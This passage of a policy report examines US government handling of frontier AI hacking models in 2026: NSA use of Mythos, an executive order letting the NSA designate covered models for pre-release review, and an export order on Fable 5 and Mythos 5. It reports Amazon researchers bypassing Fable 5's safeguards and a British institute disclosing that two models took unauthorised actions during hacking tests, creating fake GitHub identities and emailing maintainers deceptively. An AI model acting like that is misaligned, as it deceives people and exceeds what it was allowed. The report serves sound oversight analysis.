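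One developer's restraint doesn't bind the others. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview. Critics of Anthropic's caution note that no catastrophe followed, although GPT-5.5 was weaker at the skill that had worried Anthropic. OpenAI also sold its Astra model to the public but limited access to the model's most powerful hacking tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company warned that the public version's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

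These objections don't show that an intelligence agency would choose better. Unlike Anthropic, the NSA, which soon began using Mythos Preview itself, would have had a reason to leave some flaws unfixed. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and governments could continue the work. In October it instead expanded its own programme for security professionals, who can now apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

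## The NSA as a user of Mythos

Anthropic publicly named only about a dozen of the organisations that first received Mythos Preview. The NSA was one of the recipients it did not name, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 19 April, which relied on two anonymous sources. That put the agency in an odd position because it is part of the Pentagon, which was arguing in court that Anthropic's products threatened national security.

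### A fight over terms of use

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began months before the company announced Mythos, over surveillance and weapons rather than hacking. In January 2026 the two were negotiating a $200 million contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The talks failed, and in early March the administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, putting an American company in the same category as the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The Pentagon also pressed its other suppliers to drop Anthropic.

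Axios reported that some defence officials saw the refusal as proof that the company might let the military down in a crisis, which Anthropic denies. Its conditions did not stop it from helping the NSA hack foreign networks, because that was not one of the two uses it had refused.

The government had applied the label under two laws, and courts ruled differently on each designation. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the other, and that ruling still stood in mid-November. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Every company that runs or updates its own model has that ability, so the same reasoning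 could apply to any supplier that tries to set conditions.

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic but has found it harder to remove the company's products. In mid-July the Air Force told large contractors to remove them from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing Pentagon business, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the article, reports that a month later a new instruction let the contractors leave everything in place for the time being. The military says it has almost completely replaced the government version of Claude, including in Maven, a system that helps choose targets for air strikes.

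### From scanning to offence

Axios could not establish how the NSA was using Mythos Preview in April, though most other organisations with access were searching their own systems for flaws. Reuters could not immediately verify Axios's report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026), and the Pentagon and Anthropic declined to comment.

By the beginning of May the NSA was also trying Mythos on Microsoft's software and comparing it with its other tools. *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) says officials told Bloomberg that the model's speed and efficiency had impressed the agency. They did not say which flaws it had found or whether the NSA already knew about them.

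Any new flaw in Microsoft's products should go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but the public doesn't know whether the NSA submitted any. Microsoft was a Glasswing partner and could search the same code with the same model, so the NSA had to expect that Microsoft would find and fix some of these flaws, whatever the equities board decided. An agency that wanted to keep such flaws for spying would have a reason to want exclusive access to the model.

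In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. About six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, helping staff use the model and adapt it to specialised tasks. According to Tom's Hardware, the newspaper's sources expected the model to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were helping with any live operation. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, wrote more cautiously that the agency had begun exploring offensive uses.

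The New York Times, citing its sources, reported on 16 August that the NSA had permission to use several versions of Mythos experimentally. The sources said the agency was testing the defences of American military networks and looking for weak points in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A former senior official compared giving up Mythos altogether to unilateral disarmament.

There is little reason to doubt that the NSA had the model, since several news organisations found sources for it and a senator later spoke publicly about the agency's tests. The evidence for offensive use is weaker. It comes from unnamed people who talked to two newspapers, and they did not describe a break-in. "Looking for weak points" in a Chinese network could mean probing the network itself or studying the same make of router in a laboratory at Fort Meade.

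On the record, NSA officials have described more ordinary work. In September the agency's cybersecurity chief said that AI would help analysts search huge collections of data, and that tasks which now take days or weeks would go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The same month, The Washington Post reported that General Rudd also plans a new organisation for AI within the NSA, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026, *NSA’s reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward ‘systemic competition’*).

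### Senator Warner's remark

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said he had heard this from Rudd.

The Economist quoted the remark, and social media users soon claimed that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, replied that it would be a mistake to take Warner's words literally. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes him as writing that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". Joshi later added that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood Rudd. The NSA's red teams, which attack their own side's systems so that others can repair them, had been testing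 internal networks with permission.

On 23 June an Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, gave another account from an unnamed US official. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing. Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

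The official's distinction matters because Mythos Preview had earlier found remote flaws in Linux but failed to exploit them. The officials did not say how many systems the red teams tried, how serious the flaws were or what access the model had at the start. Agencies keep classified networks apart from the public internet, so a foreign hacker would first have to get inside, whereas the testers presumably let the model start there.

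Even the corrected story is worrying, because a model quickly found weaknesses in some of the government's best-protected systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) treats this finding as the verifiable part of the story, although it too comes from one unnamed official. Warner concluded that developers should have to submit their most capable models for testing before release, and he did not ask the NSA to take the model over.

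### Memorandum 11

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, six days before the hearing. In it he told the national security agencies to adopt the best models quickly, and he addressed the fear behind the Anthropic dispute, that a supplier might one day switch off a model the military needs. Agencies must make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that their people depend on.

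Suppose the NSA uses a commercial model to build a tool for studying routers. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can shut it off, retire it, or tighten its safeguards until it refuses the work. A contract can forbid all this, but if the company breaks the contract, the government's legal claim won't keep the tool working. A copy of the model on a government machine would keep working. The phrase "other means" could cover such a copy, which would put the weights on an agency's machine without giving the agency custody of them.

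Agency heads must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, including work they do as subcontractors. An agency can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations or testing, but its head must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The NSA's experimental use of Mythos looks like the kind of use these exceptions cover, but it is not public whether the NSA has one.

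The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, said in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies, rather than laws or regulations, increasingly set the rules for military AI. A developer that sold nothing to the national security agencies could ignore rules set this way.

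Trump also wanted more suppliers. The memorandum gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) blames the Biden administration's policy for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". A government planning to take over the best model would have little reason to make this rule.

Some other provisions are closer to what the forecasters had in mind. Agencies may develop AI themselves where security or the nature of a mission makes commercial products unsuitable. Officials, including the NSA's director, are to plan high-security computing centres. The NSA is also to help companies protect their models from theft, for example by helping to vet their staff, but only if the companies are willing. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may go further.

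### Access lost and access gained

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, a government export order interrupted the NSA's use of Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for all customers. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some NSA analysts then learned they would lose Mythos 5. Memorandum 11 guards against companies and adversaries, so it did not protect the NSA's access from an order by another part of the government.

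Accounts differ on how much access the NSA lost. One of Defense One's sources thought that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older agreements. The official who corrected Warner's story told Joshi that the red teams had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. The Next Web said at about the same time that the NSA was authorised to keep using Mythos on classified networks. All three accounts could be right if teams had different versions on different terms. By August the agency was reportedly using several versions again.

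However much the NSA lost, the episode shows how little control it had over Mythos 5. The agency depended on a company that had to obey orders from other parts of the federal government, whereas no export official could have switched off EternalBlue on the NSA's own machines.

CISA had to wait two months even for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had briefed it on the model's abilities, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the agency still had no access, though the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre did. CISA got full access only around 10 June, according to people familiar with the matter cited in DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). A CISA team that tests other agencies' defences used the model to search government software and found a "large number" of vulnerabilities, according to an unnamed insider cited by CPO Magazine.

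Confusion is a likelier cause of the delay than an NSA effort to guard its new tool, which none of these accounts describes. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that technology officials in several agencies complained that the White House had not told them clearly how to get the model or use it. CISA was also short of people, and Trump's budget for the next year proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs. The agency's acting director has since told staff that it plans to hire, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The delay gave the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, about two months' more practice with the model than CISA, the main civilian defender.

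### Does dependence lead to custody?

Supporters of custody can cite this history. The NSA's supplier was suing the agency's parent department, some of the agency's analysts lost access because of an order about foreign customers, and several of the supplier's engineers were reportedly at the agency to help its staff use the model. An agency in that position could reasonably want a copy of the weights that nobody outside the agency could switch off.

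A copy would solve only part of the problem. The engineers would still work for Anthropic, and some might refuse to help an agency that had seized their employer's product. The copy would also soon be outdated, since by early October Anthropic's partners had a model two versions newer than Mythos Preview.

Cyber Command has chosen a different protection against unreliable suppliers. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its first chief AI officer, described it in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. The command is building systems that let its operators switch to another model regardless of who made it, even "an open-source made-in-China model" if they want one. In 2026 it has dedicated funding for AI for the first time, and it is spending some of this on trials of commercial products. Novotny said he was "zero percent concerned about politics". He ruled out running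 a hacking tool with no human involved. His plans did not depend on the command owning any particular model.

Switching models is hard because operators have to test the new one, learn its weaknesses and rebuild whatever they had adapted to the old one. The NSA was reportedly adapting Mythos to specialised tasks. The Air Force's retreat from its September deadline suggests that contractors were struggling to remove even ordinary products. Systems like Cyber Command's should make switching easier if the command builds them before it has to leave a supplier in a hurry.

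An agency also needs a good enough alternative before it can switch models. After the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and said their models could do nearly everything it had used Claude for. The NSA still kept Mythos, which suggests that the alternatives were not yet as good at hacking. Epoch's comparison of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 also suggests this. But more than 100 security specialists told the government in June that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and in September OpenAI released Astra. If Anthropic had a lead that mattered to the NSA, it probably lasted months, during which the government bargained for access instead of seizing the model.

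Rival suppliers may set conditions too. OpenAI added safety clauses to its Pentagon contract after a public backlash, and the Pentagon accepted them, according to Tom's Hardware. Competition therefore doesn't free an agency from every restriction, but it lets the agency turn to another supplier when one company's terms are unacceptable. The argument for custody would be much stronger if a single company stayed well ahead for years and refused to support intelligence operations. Anthropic did neither in 2026, and it reportedly sent engineers to help.

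On the evidence so far, dependence on suppliers has led officials to demand stricter contracts and more suppliers, and Mythos's hacking skill brought the government back to a company it was trying to exclude. But competition among suppliers also creates a problem for the NSA that no contract can remove. Each company that offers the agency a capable model can also offer one to Microsoft, Apple and the maintainers of Linux, who will use it to repair flaws the agency would like to exploit. The NSA could accept this if its only fear were that a supplier might refuse to work with it. If its officials came to care more about keeping flaws secret, they would have to stop others from using such models, which would be harder with more suppliers.

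## Executive Order 14409: the NSA's director decides which models are covered

Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The government asks developers to let it examine those models before other outsiders get them. This gives the NSA an earlier and more official role than it has as a customer, which gets a model when its maker is ready to sell it.

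### The text of section 3

Most of *Executive Order 14409* (2026) concerns the security of existing networks. The rules for new models are in section 3, which fills less than a page of the Federal Register. Within 60 days, the secretary of the Treasury, the secretary of war (acting through the NSA's director) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through CISA's director) had to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department (acting through NIST).

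The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The officials also set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a covered frontier model. They share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The order gives the NSA's director the power to make "such a determination", which could mean choosing the threshold or deciding whether each model meets it. DiMolfetta takes it to mean that the director decides which models meet the threshold. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it covers both.

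Before deciding, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials, but none of them can veto the decision. The Commerce Department helps to design the system, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult it about individual models, and so can decide without asking the government's civilian testing centre.

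The framework lets developers ask the government whether a model they are still developing is covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure. In the text, the 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", so the public could wait much longer. News reports often describe it as a period before public release.

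Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The clause limits only what officials may do under section 3. It doesn't take away their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models.

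### One model's path through the procedure

A hypothetical company called Larch has trained a model that is very good at hacking. Larch plans to give it to some banks and power companies on 1 March and to sell it to the public on 1 April.

In January Larch asks the government whether the model is covered, and officials run the classified benchmark. The NSA's director consults the others and decides that the model is covered. Larch may learn little else, because officials choose how much of the assessment to share.

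The government's 30 days begin on 30 January. People briefed on the framework in August told Axios that models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and that officials from several agencies would take part. "Employees" would have limited access to the model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the company's own staff, but it could also refer to government employees. If Nolan is right, Larch couldn't freely use its best model for its own research during February, and the government would have some control over an unreleased model.

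Meanwhile, Larch and the government choose the trusted partners. The order contains no criteria for choosing them and no procedure for settling disagreements. It doesn't make clear, for example, who would prevail if Larch wanted to include a large customer that officials considered careless.

Suppose the reviewers find on the twentieth day that the model can break into a controller that many water utilities use. They could pass the flaw to a Treasury-led clearinghouse, which the order also creates, to check vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. They could also ask Larch to strengthen the model's safeguards or to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to make it wait. Larch has little protection if the officials take 60 days instead of 30, because the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

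If Larch never contacts the government, it breaks no rule, and the order contains no penalty. The NSA could still buy the model after release and test it as a customer, but by then everyone else could buy it too. The government would also struggle to make the procedure compulsory without a statute. Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a permit system that lacked one.

Larch would still be taking a risk, because the government could use export controls against it, as it did against Anthropic. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A company that hopes for Pentagon contracts has an obvious reason to want that.

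OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 shows how far a company may go to cooperate. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company said in early June it would comply with the order. On 26 June, before the framework existed, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, having dropped a planned open launch at the government's request. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In public, OpenAI said more mildly that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, was limiting the launch at the government's request, and had told officials which partners were taking part. The administration cleared a broad launch on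 8 July, and OpenAI went ahead the next day.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the request as an order in effect, since OpenAI had just seen the government force Anthropic's models off the market. The centre is a liberal think tank and a steady opponent of Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing. The 13-day delay did OpenAI little harm. But if Altman described the arrangement correctly, the government went beyond testing a commercial model and restricted who could use it. These accounts attribute the request to the administration as a whole and don't mention the NSA.

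### How 90 days became 30

In May, it was still unclear whether the NSA would get this role. The office of the National Cyber Director was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI systems before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Axios, citing The New York Times, also reported that other officials wanted the government to see every new model first but not to block its release. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, was expanding its role in testing and had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

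Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the signed order asked for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Trump had declined to sign that draft because he thought it too regulatory, according to a comment in the LessWrong forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

Observers disagreed about who had won. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for a lobbying firm, called the change "a minor win" for the technology industry and advocates such as the investor David Sacks. The LessWrong commenter, who opposes the order, described the change as a significant loss for Sacks's side and a win for officials worried about safety. Both agree that the rest of the text hardly changed. If they are right,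 the industry's allies shortened the review but did not change who decides which models are covered.

The shorter review was more than a "minor" change for developers. About four months after Anthropic's first partners received Mythos Preview, an open-weight model nearly matched it at writing exploits. A 90-day review would use up about three-quarters of a four-month lead, while a 30-day review would use up about a quarter.

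Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, supported the order but told Roll Call that he would "go farther" and make reporting compulsory (*Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). His bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models.

### The framework in practice

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials presented the framework to a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios later reported that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to work largely from memory.

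It isn't clear whether the meeting ended in a deal. Nolan wrote that the companies present had agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted a week later that no participant had publicly described a final agreement. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that people in the industry worry that companies that weren't at the meeting won't volunteer for a review they know so little about.

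According to Axios's sources, the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define the last two terms, and in September one source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The definition is narrower than the order's because it leaves out open models, but wider because it isn't limited to hacking ability. A closed model that helped people make bioweapons but was bad at hacking might fit the framework's definition without meeting the order's threshold.

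The largest gap in the framework is that it excludes open-weight models. The framework states that it does not restrict such models after their release. A developer could therefore avoid the review by publishing its weights, although a company that makes its money by selling access to its best model has good reason not to. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models, because their makers have no interest in pleasing the US government. According to Nolan, some American developers of open models dislike being left out, because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

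On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an industry event that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and would use it. DiMolfetta points out that access could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy inside the government or using a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba also said that many conversations with frontier developers were under way, but he did not name the companies or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. His remarks don't show that the voluntary programme was running.

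The public record does not identify any model that the NSA's director has designated as covered. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Developers were already showing models to parts of the government before the framework was complete. Google said in July that it had made a hacking model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, available before release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Reports that officials have pressed companies about unreleased models concern a separate episode that autumn.

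The White House has since added more checks. On 29 September it announced a second executive order and an accord with industry, and Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by the end of the year, and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

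The task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed on these dates with the companies, but private auditors, company staff and board members will do the checking under the accord.

### Should an intelligence agency be the judge?

The best argument for letting the NSA decide is that its staff know how real intrusions work. They find flaws and write exploits, so they can tell a model that only solves puzzles from one that could get into a defended network. They also know which equipment foreign governments use and which defences have stopped the agency's own operations. The public tests of Mythos Preview did not show whether it could successfully attack well-defended organisations or avoid detection. An NSA benchmark could try to answer both questions.

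Some details of the benchmarks have to stay secret. Campus Technology concedes that detailed public benchmarks could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. A developer that knew the exact tasks could also train its model to fail them to avoid designation.

But the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The government could publish the framework's steps, deadlines and rules for choosing partners without revealing any tests. When Axios asked about this in August, a White House official replied that officials weren't going to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

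Supporters can also point out that the NSA has staff and secure buildings, while CISA has lost a third of its workforce and Commerce's testing centre has a small budget and no settled leadership. That is a practical reason to use the NSA in 2026, but the administration helped create the problem. In June it issued a directive curbing the testing centre, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. Funding the centre at the level of its British counterpart would cost roughly $80 million a year, about 3 percent of what Congress gave Cyber Command for fiscal year 2025.

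The more serious objection is that the NSA's director would have an incentive to call many models covered, because each designation gives the agency early access. If the agency had Larch's model for 30 days before the trusted partners, it could run thousands of copies against Windows, routers and phones, and collect flaws that nobody else yet had the means to find. It could also have a say in who gets the model next, and therefore in whose software is repaired first.

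Several things limit that danger. The 30 days are a maximum, and the developer can refuse. The NSA also protects military and classified networks, which run much of the same software, so it has reason to want flaws fixed. New flaws should go through the equities process, where other departments can argue for disclosure. The order also provides for "use" requirements on the government's access, which could forbid the agency from using a model it received for testing to hunt for exploits.

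Nobody outside the process can check whether the framework contains such a ban, so the secrecy makes the conflict of interest worse. The NSA is asking companies and the public to assume that it has restricted itself, which it could show by publishing its rules. The simplest remedy would be to publish the limits on use, even if everything about the benchmark stayed classified.

The Federation of American Scientists instead wants the Pentagon to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centres don't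 depend on AI companies for money, which makes them more independent than auditors those companies hire. But they depend on the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at standing up to the NSA when its interests were at stake.

Even an honest test can miss improvements if officials run it only once, as the change between two versions of Mythos Preview showed. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that any trigger, whether a published number or a classified assessment, should be a first screen followed by other checks, including some for changes made after the original training. The order directs officials to maintain the benchmark but has no rule about retesting a model after an update.

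Public trust is harder to weigh. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence of anything like that. The same concern is a reason some people might prefer to have a general, rather than a White House aide, decide which models are covered. But the president can dismiss the general, as Trump dismissed Timothy Haugh in 2025, and secret criteria would make it hard to see whether political pressure had affected a decision.

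The United States could have a tester whose staff have security clearances but no use for unpatched flaws, though Congress would have to create and fund it. Hawley's bill would use the Department of Energy, a civilian department whose laboratories design nuclear weapons. Its staff handle highly classified material without also breaking into foreign computers. That example weakens the argument, which defenders of the NSA's role may make, that a civilian agency would soon be just as closed because any competent tester needs secrets.

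Any government tester would also become a target. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. Detailed logs and secure rooms would help, but the NSA already had both when the Shadow Brokers began publishing its tools in 2016.

### Britain's civilian tester

In Britain, the AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests the models. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises organisations on defending against cyberattacks. Britain has no legal category of covered model, so nobody at GCHQ has a power like the one Trump gave the NSA's director.

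This arrangement has let the public see much more. The institute published its results for Mythos Preview and described the limits of its tests, which gave companies and lawmakers an independent check on Anthropic's claims. The published figures would not help anyone write an exploit, so the American government could probably publish results too, even if it kept the tasks secret.

The institute has also disclosed that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests in July 2026, as Nolan reports. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. It is now building better network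 controls and monitoring.

Supporters of the NSA can argue from this episode that such tests belong on isolated networks run by people with long experience of dangerous tools. Supporters of a civilian tester can answer that the public learned about the mistake because the institute reported it, and that a classified programme might have kept a similar one secret. The two arguments are compatible, since a civilian institute could use an isolated network and still report its failures.

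The British separation is not complete either. The cyber security centre is part of GCHQ, which also hacks foreign networks, and the public can't see how much of what the centre learns from the institute reaches GCHQ's spies. The two countries differ in who runs the tests and who decides what to publish. In Britain, an institute with no operations of its own to protect does both.

Britain's institute depends on American companies for early access to models, and the new framework could affect that access. In August, nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, and British officials did not answer Axios' questions about it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In October, Conner still listed sharing models with foreign governments as an open question. If the framework delayed or prevented such sharing, the NSA could be examining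 new models while the British institute, which publishes its findings, had no access to them.

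## The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government took its strongest step of 2026 against an AI model before the voluntary framework existed. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off that night, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. Trump's executive order, signed ten days earlier, authorised no mandatory licences, but critics cited in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) thought the export controls amounted to licensing anyway.

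### From release to return

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share the same weights and differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about this. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and they referred him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent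 that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it had cut off all of them by about 10 p.m.

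Lutnick apparently intended the rule about foreigners to take the models from Americans as well. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called to say the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce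 Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June.

That day Anthropic published four commitments in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When a new model advances what AI can do in areas that matter to national security, the company will give selected government partners early access to the model and its safeguards. It will quickly warn the government about serious ways around those safeguards, and share its reports on misuse before publishing them. It will also provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other developers on a voluntary standard. Anthropic says some of this continues earlier work. The public record doesn't show whether the government made each promise a condition of lifting the order, but Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to collaborate on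 "protocols and standards and releases". None of the four promises gives the government the weights or a veto over future models.

### How a letter can impose a licence

The Commerce Department usually controls an export by publishing a rule that lists the item and the destinations for which sellers need a licence. It can act faster by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, and officials don't have to publish the letter or ask for comments first. They have often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude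 Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the government used export controls against a particular frontier model.

An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If an American company shows controlled source code to a French engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to France, called a "deemed export", though the rule doesn't apply to foreigners with permanent residence. Lutnick extended the idea of a deemed export to the use of a model, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the engineer use Fable 5. It would also have needed one for its own foreign researchers, some of whom might have been helping to repair the safeguards.

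Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep exports from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking skill gives some factual basis for fearing that those services could use them, but knows of no precedent for applying the regulation to all foreigners.

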